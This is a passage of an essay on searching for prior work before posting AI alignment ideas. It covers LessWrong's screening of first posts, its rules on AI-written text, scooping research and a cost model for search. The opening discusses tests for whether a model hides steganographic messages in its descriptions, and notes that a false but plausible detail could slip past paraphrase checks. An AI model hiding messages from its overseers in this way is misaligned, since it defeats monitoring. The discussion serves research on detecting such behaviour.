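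The catalogue's counterexamples still apply, though. In early runs without initial training on readable summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To test the final system for hidden messages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased its descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the phrasing and order probably carried little hidden information. The researchers still expect that enough further training would eventually produce steganography.

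These tests address the contest's simpler counterexample but not the harder one, because a message hidden in a false but plausible detail would survive translation. The descriptions contain many false details, and deleting them harmed the reconstructions less than deleting true ones, although the results were noisy. A more direct test would replace each false detail with another that fits the context equally well and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

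## How LessWrong screens first posts by new users

The contest's organisers could prepare answers in advance because every entry addressed the same problem. LessWrong's moderators have to judge first posts on any subject, usually within a few minutes. Many of these posts propose ideas about AI, so a moderator may be the first person to recognise that a newcomer's idea is old, or the only person to read it if it is new.

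### The process introduced in 2023

*LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* announced heavier moderation on LessWrong in April 2023. Many people were joining to discuss AI without knowing the site's standards or its past discussions. The LessWrong team compared the site to a university, which has room for students as well as professors but doesn't admit everyone. The team wanted to treat some questions as more or less settled so that members could work on harder ones.

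*[New] Rejected Content Section* describes the system the team had built by early May. A team member reads each new user's first post or comment before it appears on the site. The team puts anything it rejects on a public page, usually with an explanation.

Moderators had often approved a weak post, downvoted it and left the rest to readers' votes. This wasted readers' time, and the post could still turn up in search results. Blocking the post avoided both problems, but nobody outside the team could see what had been blocked, and the moderators often disagreed among themselves. The public page lets anyone look for mistakes and challenge a decision, privately or on the site.

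The team told newcomers they should be less afraid to post than before, since a moderator's feedback hurts less than downvotes from many readers. It also advised them to start with something short. A draft FAQ for rejected authors warned that the team couldn't promise to answer appeals.

One reader who browsed the public page found an article in Chinese, a video message to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a lot of fiction and beginners' questions. The reader thought an occasional question from a beginner was useful, perhaps as a reminder to update an FAQ. But when there are too many, they go unanswered or only other beginners answer them.

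Rejected posts can also be prior work, but they are hard to search. A copy of LessWrong's moderation log from 2024 shows the opening lines of rejected posts and comments, but not the reasons for rejecting them. Someone looking for a particular idea would have to read through the list and guess which items to open. If a confusing post on the list contains a good idea, someone else will probably have to rediscover it.

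### The standard reasons for rejection

Moderators choose from a list of standard reasons for rejecting a post, each with an explanation that goes to the author, and often add more specific comments. The 2023 list included beginner-level writing about AI, muddled reasoning, an unclear introduction and gratuitous offensiveness.

The reason closest to a judgement of novelty is "Not addressing relevant prior discussion". It applies when a post ignores earlier discussion that much of LessWrong's audience knows, or argues against a position without making clear who holds it. LessWrong recommends linking to existing posts, and suggests that authors who don't know where to look try the site's search or concept pages, or ask in a monthly open thread.

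An author who gets this message learns that somebody has discussed the topic before, but the moderator doesn't have to name the earlier work. If the moderator doesn't name it, the author must search for it, perhaps with the same words that failed the first time. A moderator who knew the standard term could add it in seconds. The open thread is probably the best of the suggestions, because people can recognise an idea described in unfamiliar words.

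Moderators also had trouble finding the right references. The April announcement says they often noticed that a comment lacked some of the site's basics, but these weren't well indexed. The draft FAQ put the site's core readings at more than half a million words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

In the comments, a moderator suggested a shorter course for people whose posts about AI hadn't met the standard: about 16 hours of reading, then about four hours of thinking, preferably about one small question they couldn't yet answer. The moderator was happy to lose people who had confused ideas and wouldn't do the work. About 20 hours is reasonable for someone who hopes to become a researcher, but it is a lot to ask of a specialist in another field who has a single good objection.

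The same moderator began a list of common mistakes in posts about AI, with a reply to each. One mistake was to propose an AI that does nothing. The moderator replied that such an AI would be expensive and useless, since other people would still build AIs that do things. Another was to propose that an AI do something helpful-sounding without explaining how to make it do so. The moderator replied that nobody knew how to point an AI at a goal that precisely, but added that this wasn't completely settled, since another researcher partly disagreed. Such a list could work like the contest's catalogue of counterexamples.

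A commenter worried that newcomers would think they weren't allowed to question the site's basic assumptions. The commenter distinguished questioning those assumptions from repeating an argument that people had already answered many times, such as "we can just unplug it". The distinction is sound but hard to apply quickly. A post that begins with unplugging might go on to make a new point about who controls the power supply, and a moderator who stopped at the first paragraph would wrongly dismiss it.

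LessWrong doesn't require a first post to contain a new idea. In 2023 a moderator sketched a scale of contributions from 0 for spam to 7 for the work of top researchers, with "novel and interesting" at 5. The team had been accepting posts at level 2 or above, and the moderator expected it to start requiring between 2.5 and 4. The standard explanation for rejecting weak AI posts lists a new and interesting point as one of several things moderators look for, along with good reasoning, new evidence and building on earlier discussion. A newcomer who links to an old proposal and tests it should therefore have a better chance than one who claims to be the first to propose it without searching for earlier work.

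### Two kinds of error

The moderator who sketched the scale also described screening as a trade-off between accepting bad posts and rejecting good ones. Moderators can improve their judgement over time, but at any given level of skill, a stricter standard that keeps out more bad posts also rejects more good ones. The moderator thought the right standard depended on how many people were joining. A site with few newcomers can be lenient, but one with ten times as many may have to reject more good posts to avoid being overwhelmed.

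Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 new users each submit a post and five of the posts contain a new and worthwhile idea. If moderators approve 80% of those five and 10% of the other 95, they publish four good posts and nine or ten others, and reject one good post.

The table shows what could happen if submissions rose to 1,000. In the last row, moderators tighten their standards until they approve only 1% of the other posts, which also cuts their approval rate for good posts to 40%.

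| Case | Good posts approved | Good posts rejected | Other posts approved | Good share of approved posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 submissions, 5 good | 4 | 1 | 9 or 10 | 30% |
| 1,000 submissions, 50 good | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 1,000 submissions, 5 good | 4 | 1 | About 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 submissions, 5 good, higher bar | 2 | 3 | About 10 | 17% |

If the mix of submissions stays the same, readers get ten times as many good posts and the share of good ones doesn't change, though the site now loses ten good posts. If all the extra submissions are weak, the outcome is much worse, because readers must look through about 100 weak posts to find four good ones. The higher bar reduces the number of weak posts to about ten again, but the site loses three of its five new ideas.

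Moderators' time is limited too. At five minutes each, 100 submissions take a little over eight hours to review, and 1,000 take about 83 hours. If moderators respond by spending less time on each post, they will probably make more of both errors.

A rejected idea can still reach readers if its author tries again. In the last row of the table, suppose the explanations help two of the three authors write versions that moderators approve. Then only one good idea is lost, the same number as under the more lenient bar. Naming the relevant earlier post takes a moderator extra time, but it is one of the few ways to lose fewer good ideas without letting in more weak posts.

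### AI-written submissions

Language models made it much easier to write a long post, and LessWrong soon received many more weak ones. In comments on the March 2025 post *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a moderator reported four or five AI-written submissions a day. They were "very evidently much worse" than the other submissions, though moderators sometimes failed to catch one.

The 2025 policy allowed people to use AI as a writing assistant if they added significant value, checked every claim and vouched for the result. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. They also had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited AI text could go in a labelled, collapsible section.

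The team revised these rules in 2026 in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The team admitted that the rule about style had in effect banned AI writing, and that moderators had enforced the ban fairly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on established ones. Under the revised policy, any text that a model wrote or substantially edited must go in a block labelled as AI output, even if a person edited it afterwards. Text that a model only lightly edited is exempt. Software rejects posts that score too high on a test for unlabelled AI text, now including posts by established users.

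The rule for newcomers is stricter. A note on the 2025 policy now bars first-time writers from including any AI-written text. They can still use a model for research, including to look for prior work, because the 2026 definition of AI output excludes facts and arguments that a person found with a model's help and then wrote up in their own words. They should still read the sources themselves.

Some figures for early 2026 come from a critic of the policy who searched the public list of rejections. The critic counted about 12 posts that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing over six months, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone. These figures don't show what share of first posts LessWrong rejects, because the critic left out rejections made by software, which were the vast majority of rejections for AI writing, and the 507 accepted posts include posts by established users.

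### Arguments about the AI rules

The team's main argument for the 2026 revision is that a post is a kind of testimony. Readers want to know what the author believes and to ask about it. If a model wrote a confident sentence, the author may realise only when challenged that they aren't confident at all. This matters particularly for claims of novelty, because "I found no earlier proposal" is useful only if somebody searched, and a model can produce that sentence without a search.

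Neel Nanda objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He often dictates a draft, has a model clean it up in his style, and edits the result. Moderators replied that transcription with light editing was fine, and that the detector had scored all the posts he mentioned at zero. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text as much as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that people, including some with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether this was true.

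Another user's experience supports the moderator. This user dictated drafts of two-thirds of a long series, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first noticed nothing wrong with the results. On rereading, the user found them basically useless for other readers and rewrote them by hand, but mostly blamed the dictation for leaving too much unexplained.

A non-native speaker of English made a stronger objection to the 2025 policy. This commenter had original ideas but relied on a model to correct grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee that the result wouldn't look AI-written. A moderator regretted the unfairness but thought exceptions would be unworkable, because the team already had too much to review without investigating each author's reasons. The team gave a similar answer to someone who asked about mental disabilities. Another non-native speaker said a writer could risk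 a few errors or ask a person to check the text.

Under later guidance, people who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and have a model translate the text word for word, which usually doesn't set off the detector. It's unclear how this fits with the ban on AI text in first posts, so a newcomer would be wise to ask a moderator first.

The critic who counted the rejections wanted moderators to judge posts by their content instead of by who wrote them. The critic feared that moderators would otherwise treat the result of months spent guiding a model through serious alignment research like a careless essay. A moderator replied that models couldn't yet do such research almost unaided, and that the site would have to rethink its approach if they could. AI agents did propose and test fixes for particular alignment failures in 2026, so the critic's concern is no longer hypothetical.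 But under the policy, such researchers can still publish their findings by writing them up themselves.

Labelling AI text also doesn't show whether the facts in a post are right. One reader cared much more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had written the sentences, and suggested marking any of those facts that nobody had checked. The 2026 policy doesn't require this. An author could write every word of a post and still repeat a model's mistaken claim that an idea was new.

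A commenter on the 2025 policy suggested giving new authors a standard prompt that asks a model to criticise their drafts. The commenter had asked a model how an alignment researcher might react to a draft, and found the answer very useful. The draft was much better as a result, but still unpublished. Such a prompt could spare moderators some weak posts. If it also asked for the closest earlier proposals, with links, authors could learn the standard terms before submitting.

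The EA Forum's team was less sure that a general rule could work. When a user proposed banning posts written wholly by AI, the head of the team pointed out that a model can help someone publish ideas they would never otherwise have written up. The team sometimes moved poor posts off the front page, but decided case by case. Deciding this way is easier on authors but leaves readers with more to sort through.

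### Some rejected alignment posts

One short post asked why people assume that an AI with an excellent understanding of the world wouldn't also become morally good. A moderator rejected it as low-quality or beginner-level, with a standard explanation that pointed to introductory material and a thread for questions about AI. A well-known answer to the question is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The author would probably have found the term in the introductory material, but a link to the thesis would have been quicker and would have shown what a better post needed to argue against. Some philosophers think that anyone who truly understands what is right must have some motivation to do it, and a careful argument from that view would challenge the thesis directly.

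Another author tested a short framework meant to make a language model reason from a single statement of truth. On 400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, a small open model gave them a little more than half the time without the framework and less than 2% of the time with it. The author published the code and invited others to break the framework. LessWrong sent an automatic message rejecting the post for relying on AI-written text. That may have been a fair judgment of the writing, but the author got no help with the idea. A reviewer could have helped by pointing to earlier work on safety instructions in prompts and asking how often the model now refused harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything also gives no harmful answers.

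The same standard reason appears on Deckard's (2025) post, *Why Scaling Creates “Out-of-Nowhere” Jumps*. According to its explanation, LessWrong had been "inundated" with AI-written work by new users, including posts that invent terms for how language models work, often centred on ideas such as emergence or consciousness. Researchers often discuss sudden jumps in what larger models can do as "emergent abilities". "Emergence" is therefore almost the right search term, but the explanation presents it as a warning sign, so Deckard would have no reason to look it up.

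A fourth author proposed using life as a measure of whether an AI is aligned, and wrote about the rejection on the EA Forum. By the author's account, the post was first judged too simple and then, after the author added detail, too complex. A moderator then declined to read it closely enough to judge the idea, and didn't expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The author tried again in an open thread and was banned. A reader on the EA Forum also found the post scattered and hard to follow, so the moderator had good reason not to spend long on it.

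But this author had asked to be told if the idea was wrong, and the moderators' list of common mistakes included a suitable reply. The reply is that even a perfect measure of alignment doesn't show how to make an AI pursue the thing being measured. Linking to it would have taken the moderator no longer than commenting on the post's length, and the author could have used it to look for earlier work on the harder part of the problem.

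## What it costs to rediscover an idea and to dismiss one

An author who doesn't search for prior work may spend months on an old idea. Readers may also miss a new idea if they dismiss it too quickly. But searching takes time, and rediscovery has some benefits. How long an author should search depends on how large these effects are, and researchers have measured some of them in other sciences.

### What a rediscovery wastes

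Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy tells this story in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on innovation, to show how far American and Soviet mathematics had drifted apart.

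Most people who miss prior work lose much less than 20 years, but they may also coin new terms for it, as Casper said safety researchers had done for entanglement. Later researchers then have to search for both sets of terms. People who miss prior work may also miss a refutation. Someone who reinvents the compensation formula for shutdown without finding the earlier papers may spend months building on it before noticing its known flaws.

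A field can also keep restating an idea without improving it. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, gave the example of multiple discovery itself, the observation that people often make the same discovery independently. Scientists, historians, lawyers and Marxists had pointed this out over the centuries, but the idea seemed to Merton "permanently condemned to repetition without extension".

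### What duplication is good for

Research funders in Merton's day wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication". Merton thought this made sense for routine problems, which any competent scientist will solve, but not for hard and important ones. People looking back at a discovery see everyone who succeeded but not those who failed, so they underestimate how many attempts it took.

Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent 30% chance of solving it. A single team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of five teams succeeds is 83%. A tenth team adds only about one percentage point. Merton wanted to find this point of diminishing returns for real problems but didn't know how to calculate it.

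Merton also argued that publishing a discovery doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. A second discoverer gives the idea another chance to be noticed, and independent agreement is some evidence that it is right. But an idea may occur to many people just because it is obvious, and Merton added that people sometimes make the same error independently. In the contest on eliciting latent knowledge, for example, many entrants proposed methods with the same flaw.

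A second version of an idea can also reach people who would never have found the first. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, closes questions that duplicate earlier ones. Abric, Clark and colleagues (2019) studied these duplicates in *Can Duplicate Questions on Stack Overflow Benefit the Software Development Community?* and found that about 9% got more views than the originals despite being closed. Duplicates also often received different answers. Inexperienced users were more likely to post duplicates, but Abric and colleagues still recommended that the site reconsider its policy on them.

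Finally, rediscovering something is good practice. Daniel Tan, an alignment researcher, used to abandon exciting projects after hearing that somebody else planned to do them, and now thinks this was too anxious. The other person might never start, or might do a less interesting version, and Tan would have learned a lot from the work anyway. This is a good argument for a student with a small project, but a weaker one for an experienced researcher, who could learn as much from extending the earlier work.

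### How often scientists reach the same result

In *Competition in Science*, Hagstrom (1974) surveyed American scientists and found that more than 60% had lost at least one discovery to someone who published first. About a third worried that this would happen to their current work. Young scientists and those who had already lost a discovery were more likely to worry. Competition also made scientists more secretive and more likely to change specialty.

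The risk for a single project is much smaller. According to Clancy, 1.2% of the scientists in Hagstrom's survey said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. This is consistent with the larger figure, because a scientist who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten to at least one result.

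Merton made a stronger claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that the ones needing explanation are those made by only one person. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) supports the general idea with data on more than 40 million articles. It counts two papers as the same discovery if they independently displace the same older paper in later citations. Papers can do this without making the same point, so the method probably counts some merely similar discoveries as the same. The study also found that the number of discoverers varied far more than Merton's statistical model predicted.

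Clancy similarly concludes that ideas that look important in advance attract many people, while most others attract few. In structural biology, which works out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

None of these figures is a good estimate of p, the chance, before searching, that an alignment idea already exists. They mostly count people who reached a result at about the same time, after many had checked the literature and dropped ideas that were already published. A newcomer who has read little alignment research could easily have an idea that someone posted ten years ago. But the pattern still helps in choosing p, which should be higher for an idea that looks important and follows easily from well-known work.

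### What losing a race costs

Scientists say they have been "scooped" when somebody else publishes their result first. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much this harms them, using a database where structural biologists must deposit their results before publication. Each deposit stays hidden until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if both deposited the same structure before either could see the other's deposit. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

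The losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners', or 44% of the pair's total. Most of this gap arose because the losing papers appeared in less prestigious journals, and adjusting for the journal reduced the gap to 4%. Losing a race cut citations to a novice's later work by 34%, compared with 16% for a veteran's.

The 822 scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse. They put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%, and expected to lose 59% of their citations if it happened. This fear also harms research. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their results two months sooner than those working on less sought-after proteins, and did significantly worse work.

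An alignment researcher who repeats an old forum post would probably lose more credit than these teams, which finished their work before they could have known about the competition. Clancy suspects that scientists are less forgiving of someone who starts a project after the earlier result is public, and notes that the citation penalty grows with the time between the two papers.

Teams that learned of a rival's result before finishing could change their plans. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit their work than teams scooped later, but they tended to add more structures, write more about what the protein does and build on the winner's result. So finding prior work early is useful even when the researcher doesn't abandon the project.

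### Searching first can put people off

In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post arguing that most of the field avoids the hard problems, one participant said that anyone who writes up an idea before asking language models about earlier work is wasting their time. Another commenter, who disliked this advice, used to research a topic thoroughly before expressing a view, and often got exhausted and lost interest before writing anything. If the view was new, nobody found out, and the reading and thinking left no public trace. The research could also overwrite subtle parts of the original thought without the commenter noticing.

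The first participant accepted that there was a trade-off, but doubted that thinking about a topic without checking what others had said looks good. Writing a short draft before searching would avoid much of the problem. The draft would preserve the original thought, and the author could paste it into a search engine that compares meanings. The commenter had considered writing first and researching afterwards, but rarely did so.

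### A site that links duplicate ideas

The same commenter had been imagining a site that would map ideas instead of listing posts. If several posts stated the same idea in different words, users would look for the clearest and most general description and link the others to it. Language models could suggest links, but a link would appear by default only after many users had confirmed it. Each link would come with an explanation, and people who found good links would earn karma.

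A newcomer could then post a rough idea and learn where it belonged. A redundant post would still count as evidence of how many people had thought of the idea, without taking up readers' time. An expert who thought the software had misplaced a post could vote against the link. The other participant liked the plan but wanted it built on or alongside LessWrong, and thought it had to be mostly automatic because experts have little time.

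The commenter suggested links for ideas that contradict, support or form part of one another, but put "similar" and "same" in a single category. A novelty check needs a separate link for each, so that a new idea isn't dismissed just because it resembles an earlier one. The "same" link would be used only when somebody has compared the ideas part by part.

Stack Overflow's *Handling Duplicate Questions* (2009) distinguishes copied questions, which moderators usually delete, from accidental duplicates and borderline cases. Moderators could merge accidental duplicates, which kept every answer and comment but lost the text of one question. The site preferred to keep borderline cases separate and give them the same tags, because people search in very different words and are more likely to find a match when there are several versions. Most similar alignment ideas are borderline cases, so linking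 them is safer than merging them.

### What dismissals cost

Dismissing the same idea repeatedly mainly wastes the reviewer's time. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer takes 15 minutes to answer a common proposal from scratch, while one thorough answer takes two hours to write and a minute to link to each time. The thorough answer saves time overall from the ninth proposal onwards. After 40 proposals, the reviewer has spent 2 hours 40 minutes instead of 10 hours.

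In *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon wished for a standard post of this kind to answer people who send one recurring type of rejected submission. Raemon considered these people delusional. Another user replied that language models were probably sending them to LessWrong. This user spent 20 minutes asking models where to post such material, and every model included LessWrong among its suggestions.

An unexplained dismissal can also discourage authors. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting*, soycarts (2025) complained that a reader could reject hours of work after a ten-second look. soycarts wanted downvoters to leave a short note, such as a link to a recent post with the same ideas. The top reply pointed to a very similar discussion from several months earlier. Another reader answered that authors have to earn attention, and that a post's value doesn't depend on how long it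 took to write. This is fair, but a reader who already knows the earlier post can link to it in seconds and may save the author hours.

Mistaken dismissals are harder to count because the lost ideas leave little trace. Going by Clancy's figures, others may take a long time to replace them. If there is a 2 to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody will do so within 20 years is 54 to 67%. For an important idea with a 10% annual chance, that falls to 12%. Ideas whose importance isn't obvious yet are therefore the most likely to stay lost, and a busy reviewer is also more likely to dismiss them.

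Dismissing an idea because it is old can be a mistake, since old ideas can start to work when computing power becomes cheap enough. One participant in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled people dismissing the idea of simply making language models larger because it wasn't novel. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the GPT-3 paper got little attention at first.

Refutations can go out of date for the same reason, or a reviewer may apply one to a goal it wasn't meant for. The post described a hypothetical researcher who spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge and correctly concludes that she has made no progress. A commenter objected that arguments about the worst case don't rule out a practical combination of methods. Natural language autoencoders later supported the commenter's view by proving useful despite a 2022 counterexample. A standard answer should include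 its date and assumptions so that an author can check whether the assumptions still hold.

### How long to search

Suppose an author has searched with a recall of r₁ and found nothing. A longer search, taking c more hours, would raise the recall to r₂. The chance that it finds the prior work is

[p(r₂ − r₁)] / [1 − p × r₁].

A longer search takes c extra hours and has a chance p of finding prior work that a shorter search would miss. If finding that work would save a share s of the project's H hours, the expected saving is p × s × H hours. The longer search is worth the author's time if this saving is more than c.

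In the earlier example of 1,000 invented ideas, p was 0.6 and a search with a recall of 0.7 found nothing for 580 of them, 180 of which were old. If five more hours of searching per idea raise the recall to 0.9, they turn up prior work for another 120, or 21% of the 580. If each discovery saves half the effort, the extra search saves an average of about 21 hours on a 200-hour project but only 1 hour on a 10-hour post. The five hours are therefore worthwhile only for projects longer than about 48 hours.

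An author's calculation leaves out the readers' time. If 500 people each spend five minutes on a post, that is about 42 hours in total. Suppose for now that all of it is wasted if the idea is old, and that the author would save it by finding the earlier version.

| Author's work | Cost of the longer search | Expected saving for the author | Expected saving for the author and 500 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
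| 10 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 50 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 14 hours |
| 200 hours | 5 hours | 21 hours | 29 hours |

For the 10-hour post, the author loses four hours by searching, but the author and readers together gain a net five hours or so. A forum would therefore benefit from more searching than its authors will choose to do. With these numbers, the longer search saves time overall once a post has about 230 readers.

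But readers don't waste all their time on a duplicate if many of them have never seen the idea. If they waste less than about 46% of it, the longer search for the 10-hour post isn't worthwhile even for the forum. The longer search can also discourage authors. Suppose the extra five hours make one author in ten give up, and a new idea is worth 100 hours to its readers. Since 69% of the ideas that have passed the first search are new, the expected loss is about seven hours per idea, which is more than the forum gains from the longer search.

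### Search first, ask, or state what was searched

Requiring everyone to search thoroughly first suits long projects. For short posts, it mostly takes up authors' time and may put off people like the commenter who lost interest. It also won't prevent every duplicate. According to Clancy, when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%, although some of the overlapping applicants may have known about the earlier invention and tried to get around it.

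Asking other people often takes less time than searching. Suppose the author of the 10-hour post first spends 15 minutes describing the idea in an open thread, where 20 people read it for two minutes each. If the idea is old, there is an even chance that one of them recognises it. The overall chance of finding prior work is then about 16%, not much lower than with five hours of searching. Together, the author and readers spend 55 minutes, slightly more than the 47 or so that the author can expect to save. Once future readers are counted, asking easily saves more time than it takes. But if authors ask before doing any search, the same few experts will have to keep answering easy questions.

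Authors can also state what they searched, rather than only claiming that an idea is new. This takes a minute or two. For example, an author might write, "I searched LessWrong and arXiv for 'off switch' and 'shutdown reward' and found no proposal to compensate the AI." A reader who knows the field can see which term is missing and reply "try utility indifference". If nobody replies, a later searcher can try other terms instead of repeating the same search.

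For a short post, a sensible compromise is to write a rough paragraph, search for half an hour, ask in an open thread and then publish with a note of what the search covered. For a project of several months, the author should also do the longer search and ask specialists before starting. A forum can encourage more searching by making it easier, for example by showing authors the closest earlier posts when they save a draft. If checking those posts took ten minutes and raised recall as much as five hours of searching, even the author of a 10-hour post would gain from it.
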